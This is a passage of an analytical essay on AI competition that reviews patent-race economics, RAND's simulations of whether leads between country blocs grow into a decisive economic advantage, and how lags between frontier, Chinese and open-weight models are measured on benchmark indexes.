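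The reason is the replacement effect, which *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) traces to Kenneth Arrow's 1962 work. It matters most for a drastic innovation, one so much better that the old technology can no longer compete. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a year from its current product, and a drastic innovation would earn its owner $150 million. The monopolist would gain $50 million, because the new profit would replace the old. A challenger with no existing profit to replace would gain the full $150 million.

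In *Patent Races with a Sequence of Innovations*, Reinganum (1985) applied the idea to a series of inventions. In that model, a firm enjoys a temporary monopoly but "is soon overthrown by a more inventive challenger".

Many early race models, including some of Reinganum's, leave out accumulated knowledge. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that no firm can ever pull ahead if past research has no effect on the present chance of a discovery. That assumption fits AI poorly, because a developer's past experiments, code and trained models all help with the next model.

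A follower may also take risks that a leader would avoid. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral 2000) models two firms with fixed research budgets that choose only which approach to pursue. Suppose one approach has a 50 percent chance of success and another has 45 percent, and firms that take the same approach succeed or fail together. If the follower takes the same approach as the leader, the gap can't change. If it takes the 45 percent approach while the leader takes the other, it has a 22.5 percent chance of gaining ground and a 27.5 percent chance of falling further behind. The follower may still prefer this gamble, in which case the gap widens on average, though the follower sometimes catches up.

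*Two Ways to the Top* models a follower that can choose a riskier kind of research, in which one success puts it ahead of the leader. The follower switches to this research once the gap is large enough. Making it cheaper encourages a distant follower but leads a close follower to work less, because falling far behind is less of a setback.

AI developers meet some of the conditions for a lead to last and some of the conditions for it to erode. Their research is uncertain and they rarely have exclusive rights to their methods, so a leader can't count on shutting rivals out. But the replacement effect is probably weak, because a leader with close competitors will lose its current profits anyway if it stops improving. OpenAI, for example, already led the market when it introduced reasoning models.

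Gilbert's review finds modest evidence that large firms gain more from innovations that make production cheaper, but little evidence that monopolies are better at creating new products. That fits with Anthropic overtaking the larger OpenAI with Claude Code.

### The gaps in RAND's model

RAND's model leaves out the investment decisions that firms make in the race models. It compares a leading and a following group of countries, or "blocs", to test whether the gaps between them make one another grow. Sytsma calls the lead a decisive economic advantage if feedback keeps widening it until the follower can't restore the balance in any period that matters. The term describes a difference in resources and doesn't imply that the leader wants to dominate anyone or could do so by force.

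The model includes five gaps between the blocs, in technology (*T*), deployment (*D*), hardware (*H*), capital (*K*) and income (*Y*). *T* compares the productivity of each bloc's labour, including its AI, and *D* compares how much extra labour AI provides each bloc. *H* compares the capacity to run AI, and *K* compares other productive assets such as buildings and machines. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means a twofold advantage and 4.6 means a hundredfold one.

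The income gap combines the others:

Y = 0.3K + 0.7(T + D)

If capital adjusts quickly, *K* and the income gap both grow to equal *T* + *D*. If capital adjusts slowly, a bloc whose technology and deployment together give it a fourfold advantage starts with about 2.6 times the follower's income and reaches four times as it builds more capital.

Three equations describe how the other gaps change each year:

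dT/dt = φ + λ₁T + β × min(D, H)

dD/dt = ξ + ρT + λ₂D − τ × max(D − H, 0)

dH/dt = ψ + μY + λ₃H

The first equation extends the earlier rule for a single gap. λ₁ is feedback minus diffusion for technology alone, and β adds what the leader learns by using AI widely. The leader learns only from AI that is running, so the β term uses the smaller of *D* and *H*. In the second equation, better technology encourages deployment, but a hardware shortage holds it back. In the third, extra income pays for hardware. When hardware is short, *H* also replaces *D* in the income equation.

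| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁ | Rate at which a technology gap grows by itself (shrinks if negative) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ₂ | The same rate for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ₃ | The same rate for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Effect of deployment on technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Effect of technology on deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | Effect of income on hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
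| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage limits deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| η | Productivity of an AI worker relative to a person, used to calculate *D* | 1 to 16 |
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
| δ | Rate at which capital catches up with income, if it adjusts slowly | 0.07 to 0.12 |

(λ and β here have nothing to do with the ratio *r* that determines whether automated research accelerates.)

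A head start of φ = 0.5 that lasts a year makes the leader's technology about 1.65 times as good as the follower's, before any feedback. The head start then fades, and the other terms determine what happens to the gap.

### When the gaps shrink and when they grow

If hardware is plentiful, *T* and *D* affect each other and nothing else affects them. Both gaps shrink to zero only if two conditions hold:

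λ₁ + λ₂ < 0

λ₁ × λ₂ > β × ρ

The first condition means that the gaps, taken together, tend to fade by themselves. The second means that this fading is stronger than the gaps' effect on each other.

Suppose λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, so each gap by itself would shrink by about a fifth every year. Their sum is −0.4, which meets the first condition, and their product is 0.04. The outcome then depends on β and ρ. If the two gaps start equal, each changes at a yearly rate of −0.2 plus β.

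| β and ρ | β × ρ | Rate of change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 each | 0.01 | −0.1 | The gap halves every 6.9 years |
| 0.9 each | 0.81 | +0.7 | The gap doubles every year |

When β and ρ are equal, the tipping point is 0.2. Above it, the lead grows even though the leader's technology keeps leaking to the follower.

Because the gaps are logarithms, doubling one squares the leader's advantage. A twofold advantage becomes fourfold after one doubling, 16-fold after two and 256-fold after three. If the leader starts with twice the follower's technology and twice its deployment, and capital adjusts quickly, it will have a hundred times the follower's income in less than two years. No real economy could build hardware fast enough for that, so the result depends heavily on the hardware equation.

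### Three routes to a growing lead

The most direct route to a growing lead is self-improving technology, which means λ₁ is above zero. Because λ₂ is always negative in the simulations, any positive λ₁, however small, makes the product of the two negative. The second condition then can't hold, and the lead grows.

The other two routes work even if technology leaks faster than it improves itself. The deployment flywheel is the model's version of the user-data loop. The gap grows if hardware is plentiful and β × ρ exceeds λ₁ × λ₂, as in the example with 0.9 each way.

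In the third route, the leader reinvests its extra income in hardware. More hardware lets it run more AI and learn more from doing so, which raises income again. When hardware limits deployment and capital adjusts quickly, this loop makes the lead grow if:

β × μ > λ₁ × (λ₃ + μ)

Suppose β and ρ are still 0.9, all three λs are −0.2, and μ is 0.1. The left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02, so the lead grows. But the hardware shortage slows the leader, and the gap now takes about 4.5 years to double instead of one. The follower still falls further behind because the leader can afford to relieve its own shortage faster.

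Slow capital adjustment affects the outcome even less. If hardware is plentiful, slow adjustment delays income growth but can't turn a growing lead into a shrinking one.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen parameters and followed each run for 20 years. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly. The main threshold was a hundredfold income gap. A leader that started with the same income as the follower would have to grow about 28 percent a year to reach that gap in 20 years if the follower grew 2 percent.

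| Head start | Lead shrinks: fast capital | Lead shrinks: slow capital | Hundredfold gap: fast capital | Hundredfold gap: slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The lead eventually shrinks in about a fifth of the runs, however long the head start is. But a longer head start gives the feedback a larger initial gap to amplify, so more of the growing leads reach a hundredfold gap within 20 years.

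The remaining runs, about 28 percent of the total, also count as diverging, but the leader is hardly dominant in them. After 20 years, it is on average only about 30 percent richer than the follower.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) included self-improving technology. Another 80 depended on reinvestment in hardware, and only two on the deployment flywheel alone. The flywheel rarely produces such a gap by itself because deployment usually grows until it runs short of hardware, and reinvestment then becomes the main source of growth. According to Sytsma, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-improving technology and about 14.5 years without it. Some runs with self-improving technology took only three years.

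### Trying to stop a growing lead

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could prevent a hundredfold gap by acting once the leader had five times its income. One policy, "full-stack denial", slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware. The other, "ecosystem containment", makes it harder for the leader to spread its AI, for example by keeping it out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy kept the gap below a hundredfold in runs that would otherwise have reached it.

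| Policy | Strength | With self-improving technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Where strong denial failed, it delayed the hundredfold gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-improving technology and 6.9 years without it.

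Denial does badly against self-improving technology partly because of how Sytsma defined it. Even the strong version lowers λ₁ by only 0.06, while λ₁ can be as high as 0.50. The test is therefore weak evidence about a policy that could stop most of the leader's research. The results without self-improving technology are also less certain than they look, because they come from only about 80 runs.

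Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The results support this conclusion better for self-improving technology, where strong denial worked about 25 percent of the time if it began early enough. Without self-improvement, force mattered a great deal. At a fivefold gap, making denial three times as strong raised its success rate from 30 to 93 percent. Strong denial also worked about equally well across a range of early starting points.

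These tests are also only indirectly relevant to American chip controls, which a leader imposes on a follower. The model instead has the poorer follower restrict the leader, and assumes that it can.

### How much depends on the technology term

Sytsma chose wide ranges to explore what could happen and gave every value in each range the same chance, so the simulations do not show that a hundredfold gap has about a 50 percent chance of happening. The range for λ₁ is −0.30 to 0.50, which means that in 62.5 percent of the draws a technology lead reinforces itself by assumption. At most about 37.5 percent of runs could have ended with the lead shrinking, whatever the other parameters were.

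Of the roughly 2,500 runs above zero, where technology improves itself, about 78 percent reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the roughly 1,500 runs below zero, where it does not. The lead shrank in more than half of the runs below zero.

A 10 percent chance of self-improving technology therefore implies a hundredfold gap in about 13 percent of cases, and a 90 percent chance implies one in about 70 percent. The model can't be used to determine which probability is right, because λ₁ is one of its assumptions.

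The upper limit of λ₁ is itself a rough guess. Sytsma starts from estimates that software efficiency doubles every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year, and that automating research could quadruple this rate, adding 4.2 a year. Sytsma then assumes "for simplicity" that half of software progress matters to the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader, which gives 0.53, rounded down to 0.5. If only a tenth stayed with the leader, the limit would be 0.21, and 41 percent of draws would be above zero.

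Sytsma calls every run with a positive λ₁ an "intelligence explosion", including some that are very slow. A technology gap that grows by itself at 1 percent a year, for example, takes 69 years to double.

The reinvestment range also leans toward large effects. It runs from about 0.4 percent of world output, roughly what was spent on cloud infrastructure in 2025, to 10 percent, which represents something like wartime mobilisation. The average draw is about 5 percent, or roughly twelve times the 2025 share. Sytsma had no historical evidence for β and ρ.

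### Constant parameters, perfect substitutes and two blocs

The model assumes that every parameter stays the same for 20 years, however wide the gap becomes. In practice, a follower far behind has more to copy, so diffusion may get stronger as the gap grows. Suppose a technology gap first grows at 10 percent a year, and the rate falls by 5 percentage points for each unit of *T*. The gap stops growing when *T* reaches 2, an advantage of about 7.4 times. Sytsma acknowledges that stronger catch-up would turn endless growth into a very large but finite gap, but as this example shows, the final gap needn't be very large.

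The effect of deployment on technology probably also weakens over time, which a constant β leaves out. Search engines, for example, gain less and less from additional user data. On the other hand, a follower that falls too far behind might lack the chips or skilled people to copy what it sees, which would weaken diffusion.

The model also assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, able to do any job a person can. Without that assumption, more AI may add less to output. Sytsma finds that a decisive advantage is still possible with imperfect substitution, because AI's share of the work rises with deployment until human labour hardly matters. But in that version, output can still grow without limit as a bloc adds AI and capital. If some essential tasks always needed people, they would eventually hold back the leader's growth, and the follower would have more time to catch up.

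The model treats each side as one bloc, so it omits the competition within each side that passes some of the gains to users, including users abroad. It also has no trade in AI services, so a follower can't raise its income by buying them from the leader. It leaves out alliances and third countries, and assumes that AI systems do what their operators want.

Finally, the leader in the simulations never starts out behind in any area. Real rivals may lead in different areas, and Sytsma suggests that China's ability to deploy AI and build infrastructure could give it an advantage without the best models. The equations allow for this. In the example with 0.9 each way and plentiful hardware, if one bloc has 2.7 times the other's technology but the other has 4.5 times its deployment, the first loses its technology lead in about 11 months, and the second then pulls further ahead in both.

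## How the lag between models is measured, and what can mislead

Sytsma sets the starting gap in RAND's simulations, but researchers have to estimate the gap between real models from test scores, and their estimates vary widely. In July 2026, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 was estimated to be one and a half to six months behind the American frontier, depending on the index and the method.

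### Two kinds of index

The simplest kind of capability index is a weighted average of test scores, such as the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge). A different choice of tests or weights can reorder the models.

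The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) relies less on chosen weights. It uses a statistical model from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), similar to the methods exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that each test has a difficulty, the capability at which a model scores 50 percent, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise around that point:

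expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A computer then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the observed scores. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* reports that the index started with nearly 40 tests and can compare models that have no test in common.

Epoch AI's index uses an arbitrary scale, fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, Epoch found that five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. By that rule, a model eight points ahead would have a time horizon about three times as long.

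### Reading a lag from the scores

A follower's lag is the time since the leader first reached the follower's present score. But models come out weeks or months apart, so the leader rarely has one with exactly that score. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, for example, Kimi K3 has 157.3 points, but the frontier jumped from 156.2 to 158.6 when OpenAI followed GPT-5.3 Codex with GPT-5.4 Pro. The table shows five ways to calculate K3's lag on its release date, 16 July, from the same data.

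| Method | Leader's date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Count from the last frontier model that K3 matched | 5 February | 5.3 months |
| Count from the first frontier model that K3 didn't match | 5 March | 4.4 months |
| Draw a straight line between those two models | 18 February | 4.9 months |
| Use a trend line fitted to the whole frontier | 10 February | 5.1 months |
| Divide K3's gap of 5.2 points by 14 points a year | None | 4.4 months |

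In July, scaling01 used a preliminary score and got the same range of 4.4 to 5.3 months, or 6.1 months after fitting a separate trend line to each country's models. Trend lines give less weight to one lucky release, but they hide a real change of pace. The choice of index mattered more than the method, since the same model was only about 1.5 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index, or 2.9 months by trend lines.

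The measured lag also depends on when it is measured. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) records each lag on the day a new open-weight model comes out. GLM-5.2, for example, was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, the closed model it had matched. The lag then grows until the next open model arrives. Suppose a follower releases a model every six months, each four months behind the leader. A chart of release-day lags would show a steady four months, but the lag would climb to ten months just before each new release and average seven.

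### Why eight points came out as four months

Epoch AI compared open-weight and closed models from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found that the best open model was 8 ECI points behind on average (90 percent interval 7 to 11). The frontier has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points would be about seven months of progress (8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9), but Epoch reported an average lag of four months.

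Most of the difference comes from Epoch's definition of catching up. ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the test results. It treats an open model as level with an earlier frontier model if the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of those recalculations. An open model can therefore count as level even if it is probably worse. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The remaining month is roughly what one would expect from dividing by an average pace when the frontier moves in jumps.

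On the last day of Epoch's period, Kimi K2.6, the best open model, had 151.6 points and GPT-5.5 Pro had 159.4, a gap equal to 6.6 months of progress at the average pace. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had been the first model to pass 151.6, on 18 November 2025, which gives a lag of 6.3 months. But Gemini 3 Pro scored less than two points above Kimi K2.6, and GPT-5.2 Pro less than three, while each score was uncertain by several points. If Kimi K2.6 counts as level with both of them but behind GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out on 5 February 2026, its lag is only 3.7 months.

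Six months is the better estimate of how far behind the open models were, and four months is closer to a lower bound. Epoch's rule also makes it easier for a follower's model to count as level with the leader's when it has had less testing, because its score is then more uncertain.

Epoch also revises old scores as new results come in. By September, GPT-5.5 Pro had risen to 161.7 points and Kimi K2.6 had fallen to 151.0, so the gap between them had grown from 7.8 points to 10.7, though neither model had changed. By central estimates, the revised scores still put Kimi K2.6's lag on 28 May at 6.3 months, because Gemini 3 Pro was still the earliest model to score above it. A lag in months can therefore be less sensitive to revisions than a gap in points.

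### Tests that make followers look closer

Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, plausibly because their developers train harder for public tests. Lags based mainly on public tests are then too short. Private tests can make the lag look too long, because evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a faulty set-up there lowers the model's score.

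Old tests also hide gaps between models because every good model scores near the top. Suppose two models have 150 and 158 ECI points and a test has a slope of 0.2. If the test's difficulty is 150, the models score 50 and 83 percent. If it is 130, they score 98.2 and 99.6 percent and look nearly equal. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the science test GPQA Diamond from its index in September for this reason.

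Removing easy questions widens the apparent gap between models. Artificial Analysis's physics test started with 70 questions, and the company removed 30 that seven frontier models had solved on every attempt. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72 percent and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 45 percent. If both also solved the 30 easy questions, they would score 84 and 69 percent on the full set, a gap of 15 points instead of 27.

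Gaps in Elo ratings, which come from judges choosing the better of two answers, can also look small once they are converted into index points. A model with a 100-point Elo lead wins about 64 percent of the time. Artificial Analysis converts Elo ratings for its index by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so that lead becomes 5 percentage points on the Elo-rated test. Because the test has 15 percent of the weight, the lead adds only 0.75 points to the index.

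Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concluded that the gap between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figures for early 2026, in which the best open-weight models, which were Chinese, trailed by about 8 ECI points.

The mix of tests can reverse a trend. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a line to the open models' lag on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that it would reach zero on that date. Dborin didn't believe it, and did the same for 18 separate measures from the same company. The average lag was flat at just under five months. The lag on coding had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other tests had grown moderately. The date has now passed, and no open model has caught up.

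### Release dates and hidden models

The lag between models is usually measured from one release date to another, but a developer may have had its model for months before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before release. They also estimate that 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5. Equal delays cancel out, but if a leader waits 114 days and a follower waits 30, release dates make the lag look 84 days too short.

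Researchers usually measure the lag from when the leader's models first passed the follower's current level, and a model that the leader keeps private doesn't necessarily change that date. Kimi K3 scored well below Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so adding Mythos to the data doesn't change when American models first passed K3's level, though it does show that K3's developer has further to go. scaling01 estimated Mythos at 161 ECI points and projected that Chinese models would reach that level in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. That is about twice the lag measured the usual way, but it is a forecast, with a 90 percent range of roughly 9 to 14 months.

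### Cost and the number of copies

An index usually shows a model's best score, whatever it cost. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest effort setting, for $10.04 a task, and 35 at its lowest, for $0.98. That 23-point difference is nearly twice the gap between Opus 5.5 and the best open-weight model. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 for $1.27 a task, about an eighth of the cost of Opus 5.5 at its highest setting.

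Comparing models without considering cost can favour either the leader or the follower. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found Kimi K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5 at about a third of the cost per task, which made it more competitive than its score alone suggested. Followers don't always have a cost advantage, and a developer with few chips can sell a cheap model but still be unable to run many copies of it.

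### The new index of October 2026

On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index with version 5. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on the old version and 12 points behind on the new one. The company added tests of software engineering and scientific research, replaced or revised several others, and raised the share of the index that uses private questions or answers to 60 percent.

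More than half of the new gap comes from two public tests, so private tests exposing models trained for the public ones can explain less than half of it. Artificial Analysis found the widest differences on these two tests, HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult academic questions, and Terminal-Bench-Science, which has agents carry out scientific research tasks. Opus 5.5 beat Kimi K3.1 Pro by 31 points on HLE-Diamond, which has a weight of 10 percent, and by 25 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, which has a weight of 15 percent. Together they account for almost 7 of the 12 points. Difficulty and subject matter evidently mattered a great deal. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, another public test, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model.

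Version 5's tasks are probably closer to the work people now want from AI, but new tests may exaggerate a lag for a while. Cloutier and colleagues argue that each test reflects the period in which it was written. A leader makes a new kind of work possible, testers write benchmarks for it, and followers then learn to do it too. An index that has just switched to new tasks measures followers near the start of that cycle.

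The result also depended on what counted as "open". Artificial Analysis counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weight model before Moonshot had released its weights. The best models that people could download scored 32, which was 26 points behind.

Points from versions 4.3 and 5 are on different scales, so the jump from 3 to 12 doesn't mean the lag in months quadrupled. Measuring the change in lag would require running older models on the new tests as well. Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time. Its *AI Trends* page describes the index as an item-response estimate, the same general approach as ECI.

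A change in the gap is easier to interpret when the index itself stays the same. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on version 5 of the index grew from 12 to 18 points by early December. This time the cause was new models, which raised the best American score by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

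### What a lag means in each contest

The lag between the frontier companies is often too short to measure. On version 5, Opus 5.5 was one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra. ECI can't reliably rank models this close either. Its 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to five and a half months of progress at the average pace. A lead of a few weeks may be due to chance or an early launch date, so comparing the companies on each kind of work is more useful.

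The lag between open and closed models is an estimate of how soon anyone will be able to download a capability that only paying customers have today. But it is a poor guide to any particular capability, especially a dangerous one. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 tests, and scaling01 points out that none covered hacking, biology or chemistry.

A fair comparison between the United States and China includes both countries' closed models. Even then, the lag describes only each country's best released model. If two countries had equally good models but one could run ten times as many copies, that country would still be far ahead. And if the frontier speeds up, the gap in capability can grow even while the lag in time stays the same.

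## The lag between leaders and followers since 2020

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and nearly two years passed before the public could download a model of the same size. In 2026 the best downloadable models have usually roughly matched the best models from four to seven months earlier, though they are further behind on some tests. The lag shortened mostly before 2025 and has since fluctuated without a clear trend.

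### The first model to catch up

The table lists the first models to match six leading ones. From o1 to GPT-5.3 Codex, models count as level if their central estimates on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are within one point of each other. Epoch AI uses the same margin to compare the United States with China.

| Leading model | Rival company | Chinese developer | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
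| GPT-3, May 2020 | AI21's Jurassic-1 Jumbo, August 2021 (14 months) | Inspur's Yuan 1.0, autumn 2021 (about 16 months) | Meta's OPT-175B, May 2022 (23 months) |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 (12 months) | May 2024 (14 months) | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 (16 months) |
| o1, December 2024 | Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 (3 months) | Updated DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 (6 months) | The same model |
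| GPT-5, August 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 (3 months) | Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, March 2026 (8 months) | Zhipu's GLM-5.1, April 2026 (8 months) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the same day | Moonshot's Kimi K3, July 2026 (5 months) | Kimi K3's parameters, late July 2026 (6 months) |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | None by early December | None by early December | None by early December |

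The first two rows are rougher than the rest. GPT-3 has no ECI score, so its row compares models by size, and Inspur built Yuan 1.0 mainly for Chinese text. In the GPT-4 row, the Chinese date comes from Epoch AI, and the other two are based on the models' reputations at the time. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra arguably caught up with GPT-4 a few weeks before Claude 3 Opus did. Llama 3.1 and Kimi K3 may not have been the first in their columns to catch up, so their lags are upper limits.

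GPT-3's long lead partly reflects how few companies were trying to catch up. DeepMind trained a larger and generally better model, Gopher, in November and December 2020 but didn't announce it until December 2021. Gopher lagged GPT-3 by about 7 months by training date and 18 months by announcement. Meta trained OPT-175B with a similar amount of compute to GPT-3 (4.3 × 10^23 operations for OPT-175B and 3.1 × 10^23 for GPT-3), so it didn't need a much larger budget or a great gain in efficiency. After ChatGPT succeeded in late 2022, many more companies had a reason to try to catch up.

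DeepSeek released the first version of R1 four months after OpenAI previewed o1, but that version scored below the full o1, which OpenAI had released in December 2024. The updated R1 came within a point of the full o1 in May 2025. People say China took either four or six months to match o1, depending on which comparison they use, and both are fair.

Rival companies took about as long to match GPT-5 as to match o1, but Chinese and open-weight developers took longer. The most recent lags therefore don't continue the steep decline from 23 to 16 to 6 months.

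### First place among the frontier companies

OpenAI held first place for about a year after it released GPT-4. Stays in first place were much shorter from the release of o1 to the end of May 2026, according to the central estimates in Epoch AI's data.

| Start | Company in first place | Model or models | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI | o1 | 110 |
| 25 March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 |
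| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 84 |
| 9 July 2025 | xAI | Grok 4 | 29 |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 103 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro, then GPT-5.3 Codex | 70 |
| 19 February 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro, then GPT-5.5 Pro | At least 84 |

First place changed hands eight times in under 18 months, yet OpenAI held it for 84 percent of the days. Its rivals never kept it for more than a month. OpenAI's lead was weak in that it regularly lost first place, but it was consistently the company that took it back.

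Some of these changes are too small to trust. Grok 4 scored 0.2 points above o3, while plausible scores for o3 spanned ten points. Google's two weeks in first place in February 2026 disappear in Epoch AI's revised September scores, which put GPT-5.3 Codex ahead until GPT-5.4 Pro replaced it. Without those two episodes, there were four changes instead of eight. The table also leaves out Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which would probably have taken first place in April if Anthropic had made it generally available.

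Anthropic was often in front in the autumn, but it lost first place on Artificial Analysis's index to Google and regained it within two weeks. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 took first place on 1 September. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of the index on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, one more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis soon called Google's Gemini 4 Carbon "the new #1", with 60 points. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 65 according to Artificial Analysis's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

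OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in response on 17 November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that it scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra and ranked second. By 5 December, Fable 5.2 had been first for 26 days, about as long as the longest leads Google and xAI held in the earlier table.

No company led on everything. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on scientific research tasks, while Fable 5.2 was better at physics problems and factual questions. Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, scored 57 for $1.01, according to Huxiu. A customer with many routine tasks would probably have considered OpenAI the leader.

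### China's lag from one release to the next

Among countries, by contrast, the United States has never lost the lead. Epoch AI finds that American developers made every model at the frontier of its index from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese models were an average of 7 months behind over that period, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The lag reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

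Epoch AI's average ends in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed o3. According to Epoch AI's later scores, Kimi K2.5 passed o3 in January 2026, a little over nine months after OpenAI released o3.

The next table gives the lag for six strong Chinese models, all open-weight. The lag is the time from the release of the first frontier model with a higher central estimate to the release of the Chinese model.

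| Chinese model | Release | ECI score | First frontier model ahead of it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated DeepSeek-R1 | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | o1 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | o3 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | o3 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 |

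The lag averages about five months and shows no clear trend. It shortened over the last four releases, but Qwen3, released a year before Kimi K3, had a shorter lag than Kimi K3 did. These lags are measured on release days, so the average lag over time is longer.

A single developer's lag can change much faster than the country's. Just before it released V3 in December 2024, DeepSeek was almost 12 months behind a trend line drawn through the frontier. A month later, with R1, it was less than two months behind.

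DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, did not repeat that jump. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested models on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, V4 Pro solved 46 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 63 percent, and GPT-5.5 solved 79 percent. This is only one test, and Kimi K3 came much closer to the frontier on general indexes three months later.

Stanford used another kind of measurement when it concluded that the gap had almost closed. According to Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 in March 2026 and led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0, by 2.7 percent. By Stanford's measure, the gap had grown since February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 trailed o1 by 0.4 percent.

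A percentage lead in such ratings means little, because the zero point is arbitrary. If these are ordinary Elo ratings, a lead of 2.7 percent is about 40 points, and people would prefer the leader's answer about 56 percent of the time. Subtracting 1,000 points from every rating would raise the lead to 8 percent without changing how often people prefer the leader's answer. The 2.7 percent figure is good evidence that many people see little difference between the two models' answers, but we can infer little from it about how long China needs to catch up on difficult work.

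### Open-weight models on public and private tests

Nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open-weight, so the lags for China and for open-weight models now largely describe the same releases. Yet Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average open-weight lag of only three months for January 2023 to October 2025, while Epoch puts China seven months behind over a largely overlapping period. Some of the difference is real, because American and French developers made the best open models in the early years. The rest arises because the open-weight figure uses a looser definition of catching up. Under that definition, the average lag rose to four months in early 2026, or six if an open model must have the higher central estimate to count as having caught up.

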